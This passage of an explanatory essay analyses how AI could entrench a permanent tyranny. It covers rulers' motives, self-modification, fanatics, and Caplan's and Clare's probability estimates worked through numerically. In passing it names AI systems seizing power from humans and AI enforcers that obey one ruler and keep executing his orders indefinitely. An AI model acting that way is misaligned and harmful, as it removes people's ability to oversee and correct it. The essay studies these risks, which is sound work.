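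Great wealth would make stability easier to afford. Watching the whole world at the Stasi's ratio of watchers to people would cost about $4.3 trillion a year at 2026 prices, or roughly 3.5% of world output. If the population stayed the same and the economy grew a hundredfold, the same system would take 0.035%. Finnveden and colleagues argue that most people's desires are easier to satisfy as they get richer, so they would give up little by paying for stability. Some people might instead want as much as possible of something, such as worshippers of their god, and care equally about every century. Long-term stability would be essential to them because they would want to control how everyone used space's resources.

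Rapid change could force even an unambitious ruler to build strong defences. Finnveden and colleagues cite Robin Hanson's scenario of a society of emulated minds, which think fast enough to experience about a thousand years in each calendar year. A human ruler who hoped to live another 30 years would have to keep control through 30,000 years of their politics and inventions. To have a 90% chance of succeeding, he would have to keep the risk of overthrow below about 1 in 285,000 for each year the minds experience. That is only about five times the annual risk that would give a regime even odds of lasting a million years.

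The result depends heavily on how fast society changes. If society changed only ten times as fast as now, the ruler would have to get through the equivalent of 300 years, and a risk of 1 in 2,800 would be low enough.

Much of the work of building these defences would only need to be done once, such as restructuring a government so that it can continuously check its AI systems. After that, a ruler might be able to extend his security with little extra effort, though Finnveden and colleagues allow that each further improvement could instead take more effort than the last.

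A ruler could also respond by slowing the change. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that an economy doubling every six months would be destabilising for political leaders, and that those already on top would be unlikely to risk a new world order. If the leading countries could agree to slow AI development, their rulers would have less need for permanent defences, but each ruler would be tempted to speed up in secret.

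### Fixing a compromise

Groups that distrust each other may want to make a bargain permanent, even if none of them thinks its terms are ideal. Each may accept limits on its own future choices in return for limits on the others, with AI systems enforcing the agreement. MacAskill argues that the gains from superintelligence would be so large that a guaranteed 80% of them would be much better than an 80% chance of all of them.

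The framers of the American Constitution protected two of their compromises from amendment. One kept Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and a ban took effect as soon as that protection expired. The other, which has no end date and is still in force, guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate unless that state consents to lose it. A tyrant could seek a permanent bargain to protect his share of the world, but free countries could also seek one to protect their independence.

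Some groups would fix only the conditions for making later decisions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who are very unsure what the future should look like might want to ensure that later generations can think about it safely. Many groups might also agree to ban weapons that could destroy civilisation. These are reasons to build something very stable, but not a tyranny.

### Reasons to keep the choice open

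Finnveden and colleagues admit that almost nobody might want to create an extremely stable institution whose goal they could not later change. For someone who enjoys power, the ability to change course is part of the attraction. If a dictator gave an AI system unchangeable orders and it misunderstood him, he could spend the rest of his life under rules he never intended.

Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who founded a state to enforce religious law, wanted flexibility. In January 1988 he declared that the needs of the Islamic state took priority over prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. If he had earlier given a machine unchangeable orders to enforce those duties, it might have overruled him.

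Other founders have doubted their right to bind later generations. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Jefferson based this figure on mortality tables, which he used to estimate how long it took for half the adults alive at any time to die. His argument would be much weaker if people stopped ageing. With a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, half of them would still be alive after about 6,900 years.

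MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Temporary agreements can also be easier to make. Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped bring in countries other than the United States. Negotiations for a definitive agreement began after five years, and the agreement came into force four years later.

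Doubt might only delay a ruler's decision, however. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that his goals contain a serious mistake, and that he would find half of any remaining mistakes every 50 years. Waiting also exposes him to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk that someone will change the goals against his wishes. If he considers the two outcomes equally bad, he should wait as long as

0.1 × k × e^(−kt) > 1/10,000, where k = ln 2 / 50.

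The left side is the yearly chance of finding a mistake after t years. It falls below 1 in 10,000 after about 190 years, and he should then fix the goals. This fits Finnveden and colleagues' suggestion that rulers might become confident in their values gradually, over hundreds of years. But if new technologies kept revealing mistakes, the chance of finding one might never fall low enough, and he would have reason to keep the goals open.

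Even if most rulers preferred to keep the future open, it would also take only one to fix the regime's goals permanently. If each new ruler had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them would do it would reach 50% after 69 rulers. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about any society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state. To avoid this, a society would have to keep such a choice extremely unlikely forever, which would itself require some lasting rules.

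### Making a conviction unshakeable

People can now change their own beliefs only crudely, such as by choosing their friends or what they read. MacAskill expects that people will become able to edit their minds precisely, which he calls strong self-modification. A digital person could edit the numbers or code that represent a belief. Biological people might be able to alter their neurons and the chemicals that carry signals between them.

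Normally, enough evidence can overturn even a very strong belief. Each piece changes the odds that the belief is true:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance if it is false).

Someone who is 99.9999% sure of a religion puts the odds at about a million to one in its favor. Twenty independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the religion is false, would bring those odds down to about even. But if believers edited themselves to be absolutely certain, the odds would be infinite, and no amount of evidence could lower them.

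A zealot might fix his goals out of devotion. MacAskill suggests that a political extremist might make their support for a party irrevocable to prove their loyalty, and that social pressure could lead ordinary people to fix their moral views too. A ruler would probably demand such changes from his officials before he made them himself. Any official who refused would look like a potential traitor. Self-modification could therefore let a ruler fix his officials' goals while he stayed free to change his own.

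A preference that includes the wish never to lose it might fix less than it seems to. MacAskill gives the example of wanting to obey a religious teacher and never to lose that desire. A ruler with this preference would always obey the teacher, but the teacher could change his orders.

### Fanatics and malevolent rulers

Some rulers might not want the freedom to reconsider. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means, including extreme violence. The paper argues that such people would still want to fix their present values after thinking it over.

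A common proposal for advanced AI is that it should do what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. Althaus and his co-authors imagine a theocratic leader who has had thousands of people tortured and killed for his faith, and who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040. To change his mind, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. He might wish to be more devout rather than more open-minded, so an AI that followed the proposal could help him reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

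Nobody has tested this prediction, because no such ruler has had centuries to think, with honest advisers and no enemies to fear. The post acknowledges that many fanatics can reform. It estimates that 6–12% of the world's population could reasonably count as fanatics, based largely on surveys about religious and political violence. It calls this estimate highly uncertain, and a person who endorses violence in a survey may not want to fix their beliefs forever.

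Malevolent people, in the post's sense, have strong traits such as narcissism, psychopathy or sadism. They can be fanatics too, and the leaders of fanatical movements usually have such traits. But malevolent people are generally self-centred, while many fanatics are willing to die for their cause. A sadist might see no reason to become kinder no matter how long he thought about it, and might want to keep both his power and his cruelty. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts both types with "pure conquerors", who want power but would in principle be open to reflection and compromise.

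### How far ahead each motive reaches

A selfish ruler has reason to secure his regime for about as long as he expects to live. The ageless ruler with a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a fatal accident could expect about 9,100 years in power if his regime's own yearly risk of collapse were 1 in 100,000. Cutting the regime's risk to 1 in 1.4 million, which would give it even odds of lasting a million years, would raise his expected time in power only to about 9,900 years. If he also cared 1% less about each year than about the one before, everything after the first thousand years would make up less than 1 in 20,000 of what he cared about. Most malevolent rulers would have the same limited time horizon.

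A goal that does not depend on the ruler's own experience can extend much further into the future. Someone who wants a religion to be supreme in every future century has as much reason to protect it in year 900,000 as in year 9. Fanatics are the most worrying people with such goals, but someone who wants to prevent torture forever has an equally long time horizon. Groups that distrust each other may also have reason to make a permanent bargain if each expects the others to attack as soon as a temporary one expires.

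A selfish ruler might still create a permanent regime without meaning to. To survive a few decades of very rapid change, he might build defences strong enough to last hundreds of thousands of years once the pace slowed. If he had ordered his AI systems to obey nobody else and never told them what to do after his death, they might keep enforcing his last instructions.

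## How likely do researchers think this outcome is?

A ruler with the motive to fix a regime's goals might never get the chance, or might try and fail. The few people who have put numbers on this used their own judgment, not a survey of experts or a statistical model, and they estimated different things. Caplan's figures come from his 2008 chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, and Clare's come from two 2024 versions of the 80,000 Hours profile.

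| Who | What the estimate is for | Time span | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A world totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years | None | 5% |
| Caplan | Same | Same | The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Caplan | Same | Same | The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Caplan | Same | Same | Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
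| Caplan | Same | Same | The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| Clare, first version | A totalitarian state uses AI to entrench itself perpetually | Begins "at some point" | None | 0.003% |
| Clare, revised | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule | Roughly the next century | None | 0.3% |
| Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a non-trivial part of the universe indefinitely | No date | None | Perhaps over 1% |
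| Finnveden and colleagues | A society that stays stable for a trillion years is possible | No date | AGI exists; no aliens interfere | More likely than not; at least 20% as the more robust claim |
| MacAskill | Fall in the expected variance of the future's value | This century | None | About a third |

Nobody in the table directly estimated the chance that a regime will last a million years. Caplan's 5% includes regimes that collapse after 1,001 years. To turn it into a million-year estimate, a reader would have to multiply it by the chance that a regime that had lasted a thousand years would go on to last a million, which Caplan does not give. If that chance were 1 in 10, the result would be 0.5%, and if it were 1 in 1,000, it would be 0.005%.

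An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile overlooked this difference by reporting Caplan's figure as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism". It then said the real risk was much lower, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be perpetual. Caplan had not said they would be, so at least part of this disagreement was about what he had estimated.

### What Caplan's 5% assumes

Caplan's conditional figures are more informative than the 5% itself. He thinks the risk is 250 times higher if the number of independent countries falls to one than if it does not fall. Suppose these were the only two possibilities, and let w be the chance of a single world state. Then

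0.25w + 0.001(1 − w) = 0.05,

and w is about 20%. Caplan would therefore be giving a one-in-five chance to a single world state within a thousand years, and a one-in-four chance that such a state would be totalitarian for a thousand years or more. The world state would account for 98% of the total risk.

The number of countries could also fall without the world uniting under one government. If this had a 40% chance of happening and carried a 1% risk of lasting totalitarianism, the implied chance of a world government, w, would fall to about 18%. Caplan's estimate would still depend mainly on how likely political unification is.

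There is little evidence for judging whether one in five is reasonable. Assadi describes a long trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to farming villages, then empires, then a world economy dominated by one or a few superpowers. If the trend continued, it would lead to a world government. But he points out that no single state has ever ruled the whole world. The number of countries has mostly risen over the past century. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 193 by 2011.

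The same calculation works for Caplan's figures on genetic screening. If cheap screening left his overall estimate at 5%, and the two policies he mentions were the only ones possible, he would be giving extensive government regulation a 2 in 7 chance, or about 29%. Presumably he worries that a government in charge of screening could select for obedience. These conditions overlap with the ones about countries, since a world government would also set the rules for screening, so it would be wrong to multiply them together.

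Caplan warned that his answer involved guesswork. On Econlib he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger, and that anyone who feared for their own future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously. He had just written that no sensible person loses sleep over a one-in-a-million lifetime risk. But if his 5% were spread evenly over a thousand years, the chance of such a government arising in any given 50 years would be about 1 in 390, more than 2,000 times the risk he described. His lack of worry is consistent with his 5% estimate only if he thought nearly all the danger lay in later centuries, or if he cared much less about it than about a risk of death.

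### How Clare's figure rose a hundredfold

Clare multiplied three probabilities in each version of the profile.

| Step | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10%: someone invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge over rivals | 25%: future technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment technically possible |
| Ruler | 3%: a totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to use the technology to entrench its rule |
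| Success | 1%: the state manages to entrench its rule perpetually | 5%: the leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule |
| Product | 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 320 |

Readers objected to the first version of the 80,000 Hours article. One doubted that a regime would need a decisive edge in AI from the start. The reader also asked whether the regime might begin as a democracy or a corporation, and what justified a success rate of only 1%. 80,000 Hours later said it had updated the article in response to feedback, and the new steps meet most of these objections.

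In the revised version, the technology step requires only that entrenchment be possible. The requirement that one side have a decisive edge is now part of the success step. The ruler step changed more. Originally, a totalitarian state had to win the race to the technology, or the winner had to become totalitarian. Now any leader or group may try to entrench itself, regardless of who invented the technology.

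The three numbers rose by factors of 2.5, 8.3 and 5, which multiply to about 104. The fivefold rise in the success step, from 1% to 5%, understates how far Clare's view moved, because that step now also includes gaining a decisive advantage. If a ruler who tried had a 50% chance of gaining that advantage, the new 5% would imply a 10% chance of entrenchment after gaining it, ten times the 1% in the first version.

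The estimate rose a hundredfold even though the first version set no deadline and the revised one covers only roughly the next century. But the first version required the regime to last forever, while the revised steps use only the word "entrench", and the profile counts a regime as stable if it lasts many millennia. Some of the increase may therefore reflect an easier target.

In *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), an 80,000 Hours newsletter about the profile, Clare put the chance at "much less than 1%". That description fits both results, 0.3% and 0.003%, but a danger of 1 in 320 deserves far more attention than one of 1 in 33,000.

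A product like this is unreliable because errors in the numbers being multiplied also multiply. Suppose each of Clare's three revised numbers could be three times too high or three times too low. If all three erred in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 0.01% or as high as 8%. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a typical range would be about 0.05% to 2%. Clare acknowledges this and invites readers to put in their own numbers.

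The 25% in the ruler step looks low. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies about half the world's countries, roughly 90, as autocracies. If each decided independently, a 25% chance that at least one would try to entrench itself within a century would imply a chance of about 1 in 310 for each. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that people have tried to hold on to power so often in history that some will probably try once the technology exists. Raising the ruler step to 90% would bring Clare's total to 1.1%. A defender of the lower number could reply that few autocrats would attempt anything as ambitious as permanent rule, and that counting half-hearted attempts would require a lower estimate of the chance of success.

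Clare expects other people to resist, which is partly why the probability for the success step is low. The 0.3% estimate therefore depends on people taking the danger seriously, and anyone who used it as a reason to ignore the danger would be undermining the estimate.

Multiplying three steps also gives the probability of only one route, while the profile describes four: world conquest, the drift of international institutions into totalitarianism, the overthrow of a democracy from within, and entrenchment in one large country. The last might not require a decisive advantage over foreign rivals, and if the product left it out, the total probability should be higher. Four separate routes with a 0.3% chance each would add up to about 1.2%.

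Caplan's and Clare's estimates are similar when converted to the same period. If Caplan's risk were the same in every century, 5% over a thousand years would be about 0.5% per century, compared with Clare's 0.3%. This similarity is only weak evidence for either estimate, because Caplan's depends almost entirely on world government and Clare's on AI. Someone who accepted both lines of reasoning might think the risk is higher than either man does.

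### Control of part of the world

When Althaus replied, Clare's figure was still about 1 in 30,000. He expects autocracies to cooperate, so he put the chance that a totalitarian regime would keep a non-trivial part of the universe at perhaps over 1%. He added that he had not thought much about the numbers.

The 1% was more than 300 times Clare's first figure but is only about three times the revised one. The estimates also cover different events. Althaus included regimes with a fanatical ideology that might not be strictly totalitarian, and he had in mind regimes that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

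He also extrapolated roughly from autocracies' current share of world output, which is perhaps 20–25%. If none of them reformed and the balance of power held, they might end up with the same share of the future. This figure isn't a probability, and it covers all autocracies, though Althaus acknowledged that most people might live fairly well under some of them.

Multiplying the probability of a regime by the share of the future it would control gives its expected share. A 0.3% chance that one regime controls everything gives it an expected 0.3% of the future, and a 1% chance that a regime controls a fifth of everything gives it 0.2%. On these assumptions Althaus and Clare would expect about equally large losses, but Clare would focus on preventing world conquest and world government, and Althaus on preventing dictatorships that never expand.

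### What the AI forecasts of late 2026 change

When Clare made his estimates, he wrote of a meaningful chance that AI would become truly transformative in the coming decades. Many forecasters now expect this much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Previously, even the forecaster who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

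They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

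Such forecasts could be wrong in either direction, but recent ones have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, though slightly. The number Clare chose in 2024 may well reflect the same underestimate.

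How much this should change his 25% for the technology step depends on what went into it. The step combines two questions:

P(entrenchment possible) = P(AGI arrives in time) × P(entrenchment possible, given AGI).

Clare did not separate the chance of AGI this century from the chance that AGI would make entrenchment possible. If he put each at 50%, near-certainty about AGI would raise their combined probability from 25% to 50% and his total to 0.6%. If he already took AGI for granted, the new forecasts would not change his estimate, because 2028 and 2060 both fall within his century. At most, his total would rise fourfold, to 25% × 5%, or 1.25%, if entrenchment were certain to become possible.

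On entrenchment, Finnveden and colleagues' best guess puts the possibility of a trillion-year society above 50%, and they think the arguments "fairly robustly" support at least 20%. MacAskill cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which in 2025 gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

Multiplying 90% by 20% gives 18% for the technology step, and multiplying 90% by 50% gives 45%. Clare's total would then be between 0.2% and 0.6%, close to his original estimate. The match is only rough. Lasting a trillion years is far harder than lasting many millennia, so the figure for many millennia should be higher. But Finnveden and colleagues also assume that someone invests heavily in stability, and they do not say that the methods would be ready this century.

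Faster progress may matter more for the other two steps. If a few months' lead in AI research became decisive, a ruler who seized the leading project would have a better chance of success. Governments would also have less time to pass laws against such a seizure or build defences. But if AI progress accelerated in several countries at once, perhaps none would gain the advantage that Clare's success step requires.

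Forecasts about AI's research ability also don't cover whether AI would be loyal to a regime. Rapid progress makes powerful AI enforcers more likely this century, but they would be of little use to a tyrant if nobody knew how to align them.

### What MacAskill's third measures

MacAskill expects events this century to have lasting effects, and his number is much larger than the others. In his Forethought essay, he predicts that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humans, including AGI-enforced institutions, concentrated power and the settlement of space.

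This is not a one-third chance of tyranny, or of anything else in particular. Suppose the future will turn out either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0, and both are now equally likely. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Two quite different centuries would reduce its expected value by a third:

- There is a one-in-three chance that events settle the outcome completely, for good or ill, and a two-in-three chance that they change nothing.
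- Events settle nothing, but they are certain to shift the odds of a good future, either up to 79% or down to 21%.

The expected variance is about 0.167 in both cases, but the chance that the world becomes permanently bad this century is one in six in the first case and zero in the second. MacAskill's figure is compatible with either, so it cannot replace the missing estimate of how likely a lasting tyranny is.

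It does conflict with the view that, if humanity survives, nothing people do now will matter in the long run. If that view were right, causes other than extinction would barely reduce the variance.

### Does a small yearly chance add up to certainty?

A low estimate for one century might seem to become a high one over a long enough period. Finnveden and colleagues make this point about a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state, or what mathematicians call an absorbing state, which a system can enter but never leave. The chance of having avoided such a state shrinks over time, just as a regime's chance of survival does.

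If Clare's estimate of 0.3% per century held constant, the cumulative risk would reach 3% after a thousand years, 50% after about 22,000 years and 96% after 100,000. By a million years, the outcome would be practically certain. Once entrenchment had become possible, the probability of the technology step would be 100% in every later century, which would raise the risk to 1.25% per century. The cumulative risk would then pass 50% after about 5,500 years.

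The assumption that the chance stays the same is the weak point. Clare's estimate covers one century in which powerful new technology may arrive, and he did not claim it would hold for the next 9,999 centuries. If people learned to guard against tyranny and the risk halved every century, the total over all future time would be only about 0.6%. Keeping the risk low forever would itself require some lasting rules, but they could be those of a stable democracy, which is not the outcome Caplan and Clare fear.

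Other absorbing states compete with tyranny too. Humanity could die out, AI systems could take power for themselves, free countries could make their independence permanent, or competition could lead to a stable form of Assadi's evolutionary future. If society enters a permanent tyranny at rate a and all other permanent states at a combined rate b, the chance that it ends in tyranny is

a / (a + b).

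If a is 0.3% per century and b is 2.7%, this is 10%, no matter how long society lasts. Given enough time, some permanent state is almost certain to arrive, but the length of time doesn't affect which one. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that society will probably stabilise some of its features, which is a much weaker prediction than permanent tyranny.

The argument also depends on tyranny never ending once it begins. Suppose instead that each tyranny has a yearly chance h of ending, and that whenever the world is free of tyranny, a new one begins at Clare's rate, a, of about 1 in 32,000 a year. In the long run, the world would spend a fraction a / (a + h) of its time under tyranny.

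| Yearly chance that the tyranny ends | Share of time under tyranny |
|---|---|
| 0.34% (Ciliberti's average empire) | 0.9% |
| 1 in 9,500 (90% chance of lasting a thousand years) | 23% |
| 1 in 1.4 million (50% chance of lasting a million years) | 98% |

In the first row, the world repeatedly falls under tyrannies and escapes from them. In the last row, new tyrannies arise at the same rate, but the world is free only 2% of the time. Even a regime that lasts a million years is not strictly absorbing. Assadi notes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth can still support life.
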